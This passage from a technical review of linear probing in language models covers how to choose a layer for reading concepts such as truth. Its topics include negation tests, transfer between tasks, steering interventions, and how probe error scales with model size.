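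Another study of the same concept, *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), looked for a direction that many layers share. It took the difference between the average activations for concrete and abstract nouns at each layer, then extracted the main direction common to these differences. It reports that early layers separate literal from figurative uses of a word, and that middle-to-late layers compress concreteness into a single direction. If neighbouring layers do share a direction, it should matter less which of them is used to read the concept.

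Details unrelated to the concept can also move the curve. When Jin and colleagues put a meaningless "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each prompt, Gemma-2B's scores for sentiment and sarcasm took more layers to level off. Storing the model's weights with 8 bits instead of 16 had a similar effect.

### Why scores fall after the peak

The decline can occur even if the concept is still present, because layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, and later additions can obscure the concept. Suppose true and false statements are 2 units apart along some direction, and scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then about 0.92. If later layers add unrelated variation along the same direction with a standard deviation of 1.5, the total standard deviation becomes √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 and the AUROC falls to 0.78, although the classes are still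 2 units apart. A probe can avoid this loss only by using another direction that cancels out the new variation.

Researchers have proposed two reasons why concepts are easiest to read in the middle layers. One is that these layers compress the text, discarding details of individual tokens and keeping the broader meaning, which makes concepts easier to pick out. The other is that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token. After a statement, the next token might be a line break or the start of a new sentence, and the truth of the statement may not help much in predicting it. Both could be true, since later layers may have to bring back details that the middle ones compressed.

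#### Compression

Skean and colleagues measured compression with a form of entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy measures how evenly the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt are spread across their main directions. It equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length along direction i. If four directions have 25% each, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.17. In the Pythia models, which predict the next token from earlier ones, entropy dipped in the middle layers.

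The evidence that this dip *causes* the peak is weak. Skean and colleagues found that entropy and several other measures correlated with task scores across the layers of one Pythia model, but any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate. They also report that intermediate layers outperformed the last layer in every architecture they tested, including BERT, whose entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba, whose entropy curve was fairly flat. An intermediate peak therefore doesn't require a dip in entropy.

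The dip in entropy may not reflect lost detail. If 20 tokens have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, the entropy is log 20, or about 3.0. If one vector becomes ten times as long, it accounts for 84% of the total squared length, and the entropy falls to 0.9, although the other 19 vectors are unchanged. Skean and colleagues found a marked dip after additions to the residual stream and only mild compression at points such as the normalization before attention, as one would expect if a few very long vectors caused the dip. Skean and colleagues leave the causes of compression to future work.

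#### Specialization for the next token

The idea that the last layers specialize has better support, though the most direct evidence comes from vision models. Skean and colleagues probed five vision models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Four improved all the way to the last layer, but the fifth, AIM, peaked in the middle. AIM learns by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. Skean and colleagues concluded that this kind of training is the main cause of the intermediate peak.

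That conclusion is probably too narrow. Odonnat and colleagues found that middle layers also beat the last layer at classifying rough drawings in DINOv3, which is not trained to predict the next patch. They then probed a vision model before and after fine-tuning it on the data for the probe's task. The middle layers did best before fine-tuning if those data were very different from the pretraining data, but after fine-tuning, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. This suggests that the last layers fit whatever task the model was trained on, and that probe scores decline there when the probe's task is different.

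If the same holds for language models, a concept should stay readable through the last layer when the model is about to state it. The results for Llama 2 only partly fit this. Scores were highest in the last layer, and still rising, for three datasets (both sentiment sets and hate speech). The prompts for these datasets end by asking the model to judge the text, so the next token could be the answer. But the prompts for sarcasm and coin flips also end with a question about the label, and those scores declined. A better test would be to fine-tune a language model to output a label and see whether that label's score still declines.

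### When the peak means little

If many layers score almost the same, the choice of the best one is close to arbitrary. Aiersilan also tested simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. In Llama 3.1, the AUROC reached 1.000 in several late layers. The best layer was 32 for a linear probe and 28 for a probe with hidden layers, but neither number is evidence of where the model represents truth. The perfect scores may be partly due to repetition. The dataset has 200 true statements but draws on only 78 facts, so copies of the same statement probably appear in both the training and test sets.

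Many layers can be nearly tied for best even when their scores aren't perfect. On HaluEval, Llama 3.1's score stayed at about 0.998 from roughly layer 12 to layer 24. Reporting this range, 38% to 75% of the model's depth, is more informative than reporting only the peak at layer 15. A simple rule is to list all layers whose validation score is within some margin of the best, such as 0.01 or one standard error.

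Small test sets cause a similar problem. Aiersilan tested on only 80 of the 400 examples in each dataset, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Using one fixed layer per model, around 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen, would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. The differences in best layer between datasets within a model could therefore easily be noise, although the gap between Qwen and the other two models is more consistent. Aiersilan also appears to have picked each best layer by its test score, so the peak scores are likely to be slightly too high.

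Repeating the selection on different splits shows how stable a peak is. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models and three datasets of true and false statements. They divided each dataset into five parts, held out each part in turn and chose the best layer using the other four. They got the same layer all five times in only 4 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, they got five different layers.

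These figures may make the problem look worse than it is for ordinary probes. Guo and colleagues read the output of one attention head per layer, which contains only part of what that layer adds. The residual stream is a running sum over layers, so the scores of probes that read it should change more smoothly with depth.

### Averaging over layers

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to use them all. Guo and colleagues trained one probe per layer and averaged the probes' scores before converting them to probabilities:

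average score = (1/m) Σ (wₗ·aₗ + bₗ)

Here m is the number of layers, aₗ is the vector read at layer l, and wₗ and bₗ make up that layer's probe. On held-out data, the average beat the single chosen layer in all 18 combinations, by 0.006 to 0.052 AUROC, and raised the mean AUROC from 0.875 to 0.897.

Averaging across layers can help even when the choice of best layer is stable, because layers make partly different errors and averaging cancels some of them. On one dataset, the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B was the same in all five rounds, and averaging still raised the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.888. Suppose each of 32 layers has an AUROC of 0.92, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.7. Averaging then reduces the standard deviation of the errors to √(0.7 + 0.3/32), or 84% of what it was, and the AUROC rises to about 0.95.

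Giving the more reliable layers more weight did not improve on the plain average overall. Guo and colleagues calculated the weights with linear discriminant analysis, the method behind the corrected mass-mean probe, applied to the layers' scores instead of the activations. With all the training data, the weighted average's AUROC stayed within about 0.007 of the plain average's and was slightly lower overall. For 32 layers, the method has to estimate 528 variances and covariances. With a sixteenth of the data, it did worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 0.092. Shrinking the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern removed most of this loss.

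In all nine combinations where Guo and colleagues tested averaging only some of the layers, the AUROC rose as they went from two evenly spaced layers to four and then eight, and averaging every layer was at least as good as averaging eight. The full average also beat the average of either half of the network.

It is harder to say how much averaging would help a probe on the residual stream. Guo and colleagues repeated the averaging with residual-stream vectors and got similar scores on two datasets and scores about 0.02 higher on the third. But they compared one average with another, not with a single residual-stream layer. Since each residual-stream vector already contains the sum of earlier layers' outputs, the gain from averaging could well be smaller.

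Averaging probes across layers is a good way to detect false statements when it doesn't matter where the model represents them. It is less suitable for measuring linear accessibility. The average is still a weighted sum of activations, but it draws on every layer, so its score can be high even if the concept isn't easy to read at any single layer. Deeper models also have more probes to average. The full curve from a layer sweep is a more useful measure, together with the test score of a layer chosen on validation data.

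## Checking that the chosen layer carries the concept and not a correlate

A layer sweep ranks layers by probe accuracy on examples like the training examples. If another feature matches the concept on all of those examples, a probe can score perfectly by reading that feature instead. The layer with the highest probe accuracy may then be one where the concept itself is hard to read.

A statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true exactly when the city and country match, so a probe for truth might only be reading whether they match. No score on such statements can show which of the two features the probe reads. The features differ in "The city of Paris is not in France", where the city and country match but the statement is false.

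Researchers have three main ways to check whether the chosen layer carries the concept or a correlate: testing the probe on negated or restructured examples, comparing its direction between layers, and intervening on the activations.

### Transfer to negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on statements about six topics and tested them on scientific facts. At three late layers of LLaMA 30B, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate on the facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on their negations. Adding the facts themselves and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data. These probes had hidden layers, so the problem is not specific to linear probes.

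Poulis and colleagues ran a similar test at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, linear probes trained on simple city statements were nearly perfect on held-out simple statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones. An uninformative probe would score about 0.5, so these probes had learned something relevant. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple statements ranked the negated ones correctly. Testing only on simple statements would therefore give no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6.

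### The two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such reversals with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic. τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, does the same among affirmative statements, but among negated statements it points the opposite way, towards the false ones. In the city statements, τp is 1 whenever the city and country match, so t_P points from mismatched pairs to matched ones.

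Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2) in an early layer, and t_G is (2, 0) and t_P is (0, 1) in a later one. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, which is (1, 2) in the early layer and (2, 1) in the later one. The table leaves out μ.

| Statement | Early activation | Early score | Later activation | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
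| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

Both probes separate the affirmative statements equally well, but the early one ranks the negated statements in reverse. In general, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

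The ranking therefore reverses whenever t_P is longer than t_G.

Bürger and colleagues estimated a general truth direction and a polarity-dependent one by least squares from affirmative and negated statements, then tested both on a held-out topic. The general direction was accurate on both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction was accurate on affirmative statements but had close to zero accuracy on negated ones. They found the same structure in several models and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. For Llama 3 8B, they read layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class.

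Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at different layers. At layer 7, t_P explained a share of about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was declining. If these shares roughly track the squared lengths of the two directions, the formula predicts a reversed ranking at layer 7, a score near chance at layer 12 and a correct ranking after that. This fits the reversal in layers 4 to 10, although the study used logistic probes, which need not follow the formula exactly.

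The two-dimensional account therefore describes layer 12 well, but that layer is in the middle of a transition. At other depths, one direction or the other dominates. Poulis and colleagues reported these shares for only one model, so it is unclear whether the layers that Bürger and colleagues chose in other models are also in a transition.

Truth may still be readable in the early layers despite the reversal. In the example, a probe along (1, 0) classifies all four statements correctly even in the early layer. Training on affirmative and negated statements together would push a probe towards that direction. Poulis and colleagues infer that the model has not yet computed truth in these layers, but t_G already has a share of 0.1 at layer 7. Their results show only that a probe trained on affirmative statements mostly reads something other than truth there.

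### Where the reversal persists

In some models, the ranking is still wrong by the middle layers. *Represented but misread* tested base models and fine-tuned versions of them, using probes trained on simple statements and read two-thirds of the way through the layers. The table gives the probes' AUROC on negated statements, converted from the paper's sensitivity scores.

| Model | Base version | After supervised fine-tuning |
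|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The LLaMA 30B that Levinstein and Herrmann tested was also a base model, while Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning may therefore partly explain why the ranking becomes correct. It is probably not the only reason, since Bürger and colleagues also found both truth directions in the base version of Llama 3 8B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that transfer to negation depends on the model and is more consistent in more capable ones, although it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

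Probes trained directly on negated statements scored 1.0 in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models. Every negated statement in this set is true exactly when the city and country do not match, so a probe could score 1.0 by detecting whether they match and reversing the answer. The paper takes the score as evidence that the models had combined the fact with the negation, but only a probe that has to classify both affirmative and negated statements can rule out the simpler explanation.

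Transfer tests also need a word-only baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of one dataset, tested it on another, and compared its accuracy with that of Marks and Tegmark's probes. With training on "larger than" comparisons and testing on "smaller than" comparisons, the word-only classifier scored 0.00 and the probe on a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07. Wording alone could therefore explain why the probe's predictions were mostly reversed, presumably because the same number words predict opposite labels in the two datasets. With training on city statements and testing on their negations, the word-only classifier scored 0.35, so wording would explain a mild reversal but probably not an almost complete one. Successful transfer can be much harder to attribute to wording. With training on both kinds of number comparison and testing on Spanish translations,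 the word-only classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97.

### Transfer to harder tasks

The truth of arithmetic and counting statements becomes readable in much later layers than the truth of simple facts, so a layer that works well for facts can be far too early for arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues also tested equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes for these reached their best scores only in later layers. At layer 12, a probe for single-operation equations had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

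Counting over two cities was an exception. It became readable as early as simple facts did, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. With three cities, the best AUROC fell from about 1.0 to near 0.8, and longer lists lowered it only slightly more.

Probes trained on easier tasks often failed on harder ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. With 600 test statements, this gap is far too large to be noise. The correct answer was therefore partly readable at that layer, but not along the direction that worked for shorter lists. Similarly, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length contributed.

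Transfer between very different tasks is better evidence that a probe reads truth. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and combined statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The equations and the city statements share almost no surface features apart from the full stop.

A probe may fail to transfer because its training data was too narrow to find a general direction, even though one exists. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including logical, fictional and ethical truth. Each probe did well on the other types, but almost all scored near chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all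 the datasets together did well on every one.

Ying and colleagues also isolated directions that work for only one type of truth. Such directions may not be specific to one model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared category-specific truth directions in 14 small models and found that they were arranged similarly relative to one another across models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correcting for measurement error.

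### How the prompt changes the probe

The direction a probe finds also depends on what the model has been asked to do. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with prompts that began "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For simple, negated and combined statements about cities, the probe directions for the two formats were almost at right angles, but differently worded instructions produced similar directions.

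Probes trained on plain statements often did worse when the prompt also asked whether the statement was correct. For simple and negated facts, their scores dropped sharply at particular layers, while for the counting tasks the gap was large throughout. But at layer 25, asking about correctness improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. The average AUROC of the probe trained on single-operation equations rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and that of the probe trained on two-operation equations, which transferred weakly without the question, reached 0.96.

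Two controls help explain the change. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions were again close to those for plain statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with random words, the directions changed less than they did with the question, and transfer was about the same as for plain statements. The improved transfer therefore seems to depend on having both the question and the answer cue, possibly because the probe then reads a token where the model is about to give its verdict.

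Asking the model for a judgment sometimes delayed the layer at which truth became readable or lowered the best score. On three-operation equations, a probe trained on the same task had an AUROC of only 0.59 at layer 25 when the prompt asked about correctness. A layer chosen with one prompt should therefore be rechecked before it is used with another.

### Stability across neighbouring layers

If a probe's direction changes completely from one layer to the next, it may depend on details of that layer or on noise in the training data. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity:

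cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero.

Poulis and colleagues found that, for the simpler city tasks, probe directions change sharply midway through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and are similar to one another in the later layers. Directions for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists converged less. The change for the city tasks comes at roughly the depth where the general truth direction becomes dominant, so the two results support each other.

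Ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading because it counts every dimension equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, and two probes point along (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite directions. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

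weighted cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

For these two probes, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, so they rank examples similarly. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

To compare layers, a researcher can score one set of held-out statements with each layer's probe and correlate the scores. The set should contain both affirmative and negated statements, because on affirmative statements alone, a probe that detects whether the subject and the attribute match would agree almost perfectly with one that detects truth.

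Similar probe directions across layers are weaker evidence than transfer that the probes read the concept. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers would have similar directions even if the probes were reading a correlate. The probes in layers 4 to 10 were consistent with each other, yet they ranked negated statements backwards. A sudden change of direction is still a reason to investigate a layer.

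### Readability and steering

Steering tests whether changing the activations along a direction changes the model's output. It adds a vector d, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αd

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared the effect of steering with readability at each layer. Billa calls the readability measure "linear accessibility", but it does not use a trained probe. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to the activations of an earlier layer:

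scores for all tokens = W · normalize(h)

The matrix W normally converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Readability at a layer is the share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score. For "Paris is the capital of", the correct token is "France".

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, readability was zero up to layer 15 on all five tasks and peaked between layers 23 and 25. Three other transformers showed a similar late rise. To steer toward an answer, Billa added the average activation for prompts with that answer minus the average for other prompts, then measured the change in the answer's probability. Steering generally had a larger effect at layers with higher readability, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Readability and steering effect both rise with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after controlling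 for layer number.

The next table compares the change in probability at the best steering layer with the change at the layers the two readouts would select. It excludes the final layer as a candidate for the logit lens.

| Task | Best layer | Chosen by logit lens | Chosen by trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
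| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

The exclusion matters for geography. With the final layer included, the logit lens would have selected it, and steering there had almost no effect.

The comparison is not quite fair to trained probes. Billa reports that a logistic probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, and attributes this to the large number of dimensions. But that accuracy comes from cross-validation, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation, and unequal classes are a more likely one. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so if the probe was separating the two groups used for steering, always guessing "other" would have been 98% accurate. The probe's best layer would then be nearly arbitrary. The result is a good argument against selecting a layer by accuracy on unbalanced classes, but it is weak evidence about well-tested probes.

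#### Why different readouts favour different layers

A trained probe can use any direction that separates the examples, while the logit lens can use only the directions that the model's output step assigns to particular tokens. In the middle layers, a model may have the answer in a form that later layers still have to convert into a token, so a trained probe could read it at an earlier layer than the logit lens could.

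Billa's steering experiments also measure the probability of a particular token, which helps explain why the logit lens predicts their results well. The output step is roughly linear, so adding the steering direction d changes each token's score by about the score that d would produce on its own. For even and odd numbers, the target token ranked only about 13,000th in the vocabulary when the logit lens was applied to d, and steering did almost nothing. The late peak is therefore a good guide to where to change a single-token answer, but not to where a probe reads a concept most faithfully.

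Steering sometimes works best at an earlier layer than the one that is easiest to read. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that handle text, audio and images. A separate classifier judged the emotional tone of the generated text.

| Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 100% | 74% |
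| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 29% | 54% |

In the Qwen model, words for the target emotion first appeared among the 50 highest-scoring tokens at around layer 23 of 28. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best once the model has a stable representation of the emotion but before it has settled on a token. This can't be a general rule, because in Billa's study, steering worked best at layers where the correct token was often already readable. The two studies also measured different outcomes and scaled their steering vectors differently.

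Wang and colleagues report that steering was 26 times as effective in the mid-to-late layers as at Qwen's best probing layer, but this compares steering at four layers with steering at one. When they steered at one layer in each case, the effects were 0.152 and 0.021, a roughly sevenfold difference, and the confidence interval for the larger effect just included zero. They also argue that the best depth for steering is similar across models. But steering at four layers of MiniCPM had no clear effect on joy, the easiest emotion to steer in the other two models, so MiniCPM's best layer may be noise.

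Probing and steering sometimes agree. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) measured the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering in speech models. The correlation was 0.64 for speaker age in HuBERT, where the best layers for probing and steering were next to each other, but close to zero for speaker sex in Whisper.

#### Interpreting an intervention

A steering effect should be clearly larger than the effect of random directions of the same length. Even then, it shows only that the output depends on the direction, because steering along a correlate, such as the match between a city and a country, could also change the model's answers.

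A null result can have several causes:

- **The change fades.** In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer where probes worked well changed the activations there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers carried it through to the output.
- **The probe is weak.** *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with a model giving up its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced such changes by 4.8 percentage points. The score of 0.632 was statistically significant, so significance alone did not predict an effect.
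- **The information is at another token.** *Represented but misread* copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model. Copying the tokens of a negated statement transferred 82% of the improvement in the model's answers at layer 12, but nothing from layer 20 onwards. By layer 20, the final token alone transferred 89%.
- **The model doesn't use the direction.** At layer 21, steering along the direction that separated true from false negated statements moved the answers of the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus models more than control directions did. In the base versions, the effect was not clearly larger than that of the controls, although probes there scored 1.0.

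Ying and colleagues found that a general truth direction may be of little use for steering. Steering with directions specific to one type of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering with the general direction slightly reduced performance. The direction that transfers best may therefore not be the one that most affects the output.

### Choosing a layer

A researcher who wants to measure linear accessibility can choose a layer as follows:

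1. Fix the prompt format and the token to read. Collect the original examples, a second set in which the likeliest correlate has the opposite relation to the label, and a third set with a different structure.
2. Run a layer sweep on the original examples and keep all layers that score close to the best.
3. Test the remaining probes on validation examples from the second set, alongside a word-only classifier trained on the same data. Reject any probe that scores near or below chance, or no better than the word-only classifier.
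4. If no probe passes, train new ones on the first two sets together and test them on the third, which they have not seen.
5. Among the layers that pass, choose one from a run of neighbours whose probes rank a mixture of examples similarly.
6. Steer at that layer, and then across a few neighbouring layers, using random directions as a control. Count a clear effect as evidence that the model uses the direction, but do not reject the layer because of a null result.
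7. Report the chosen probe's scores on untouched test examples from each set, together with the full curve across layers.

For city facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nearly every layer from 4 onwards would pass the second step, but layers 4 to 10 would fail the third. Layer 12 would be a doubtful choice because the two truth directions are about equally strong there. A layer between the middle of the model and layer 25 would be safer. For arithmetic, the search would have to start again with arithmetic examples and would probably end at a later layer.

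This procedure can rule out only the correlates that someone thought to test. A probe that handles negation might still be detecting whether a claim is widely believed, and separating that from truth would require testing it on common misconceptions and little-known facts. If a probe fails these tests, the layer might still carry the concept, since a probe trained on different examples might find it. Even passing every test does not establish that the concept is salient, because a student model trained on weak labels might generalize according to another feature that is equally easy to read.

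## Comparing models of different sizes

Most concepts that researchers have tested are easier to read linearly in larger models. A probe on a larger model makes fewer errors when labels are plentiful, and it needs fewer labels to get close to its best score. But larger models usually also have wider activations, more layers, more pretraining compute and more factual knowledge, so the improvement may not come from the number of parameters itself.

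### Truth in three sizes of LLaMA-2

For truth, the claim goes back to Marks and Tegmark, who compared the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2 using 11 datasets of true and false statements. Eight datasets contain simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, some negated or joined by "and" or "or". The models have very likely learned these facts, so differences between sizes should mostly reflect how the models represent truth rather than which facts they have learned.

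A probe might still detect how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true. For statements about Spanish words, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability the 70B model assigned. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.89, because the most likely ending of a negated statement is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rates France as the most probable country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so probability alone cannot explain why a truth probe transfers well to those datasets.

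To decide which activations to read, one study gave the model a prompt asking whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. The researchers copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The researchers chose the end of the statement, which in the 13B model meant the full stop at layer 15. In the 70B model, the full stop carried information about whether the statement was true for cities but not for Spanish words, so reading the same token in every model may understate what the largest one represents.

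Plots of the two main directions of variation differed between sizes. On statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "sixty-one is smaller than fifty-four":

- In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller".
- In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a shared direction.

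The opposite directions would make sense if the 13B model mainly represented whether the first number is larger. The first number is larger in true "larger" statements and in false "smaller" ones.

These plots are weak evidence about linear accessibility, because a probe can also use directions that account for little of the variation. The result for the 7B model therefore doesn't mean that a probe would fail there. Differences in depth can also produce the same pattern as differences in size. Across the layers of the 13B model, city statements and their negations went from separating in opposite directions to separating in the same direction. This resembles the reversal across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

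The transfer results are stronger evidence. Probes' average accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on was higher in the larger models. In both the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on the two kinds of number comparison were over 95% accurate on Spanish words with each of three fitting methods Marks and Tegmark used.

They also tested whether the probe directions affected the models' answers about Spanish words. They added each direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. Each cell below gives the effect of pushing false statements towards true, then of pushing true statements towards false.

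| Training data | 13B, logistic | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

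The logistic directions had a larger effect in the 70B model than in the 13B model in every row, but the mass-mean directions did so only in some. The mass-mean direction for "larger" and "smaller" together improved most, which fits the plots. In the 13B model, the two kinds of statement separate in opposite directions, so their differences partly cancel and probably leave a shorter vector to add.

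In the last row, a direction for likely text moved the 13B model's answers by 0.70, although the probe classified truth poorly. Truth and probability almost coincide for these Spanish statements, so this intervention test cannot separate their effects.

The size at which a general truth direction appears also varies between models. Bürger and colleagues found one in Llama 3 8B, but Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on the older LLaMA 30B failed on negated statements. The probes and training data differed, but the comparison suggests that parameter count is a poor guide across generations of models.

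### How the error floor falls with size

Three sizes are too few to show how quickly readability improves. Wu and Wei tested 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on six tasks. For each model and task, they trained probes on ten dataset sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and repeated each run three times.

They used the last-token probe, which reads one layer, and the all-layer probe, which takes the highest smoothed token score. Their best-known constants come from the all-layer probe, so these constants do not strictly measure how easily a concept can be read linearly at a given layer and token.

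With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth fell along a nearly straight line when Wu and Wei plotted the logarithm of error against the logarithm of model size for Qwen2.5:

log E = log A − α log N

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the size law:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

The predicted error is A·N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions and A is the predicted error at one billion. The fit gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, and halving the error takes more than 20 times as many parameters. Every Qwen2.5 model was within 0.012 of the fitted curve.

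When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only two neighbouring sizes out of the seven, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and for one pair the fit suggested that the larger model was worse. With four neighbouring sizes, α was always between 0.17 and 0.25. Comparing two models of similar size therefore gives very little evidence about the trend.

The law also predicted larger models' errors reasonably well. Extrapolating from the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted the errors at 32B and 72B to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for a baseline that assumed no improvement beyond the 3B model.

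### How the need for labels falls with size

An untrained probe has an error of 0.5. As it gets more labels, its error falls towards the floor E(N). Wu and Wei found that the share of this distance still to cover after D labels was roughly

D₀ / (D + D₀)

Here D₀ is the number of labels that takes the error halfway from 0.5 to the floor. It fell from about 8,200 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 240 in the largest. On logarithmic axes the slope was −0.51, with a standard error of 0.15, so they set D₀ = B/√N. Substituting this gives the label law:

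E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

For truth in Qwen2.5 with the all-layer probe, B is about 3,400. Suppose each model gets 1,000 labels:

| Step | 0.5B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Error floor, E(N) | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| √N | 0.70 | 8.5 |
| Share of the distance left | 3,400 / 4,100 = 0.83 | 3,400 / 11,900 = 0.29 |
| Predicted error | 0.17 + 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.44 | 0.06 + 0.44 × 0.29 = 0.19 |

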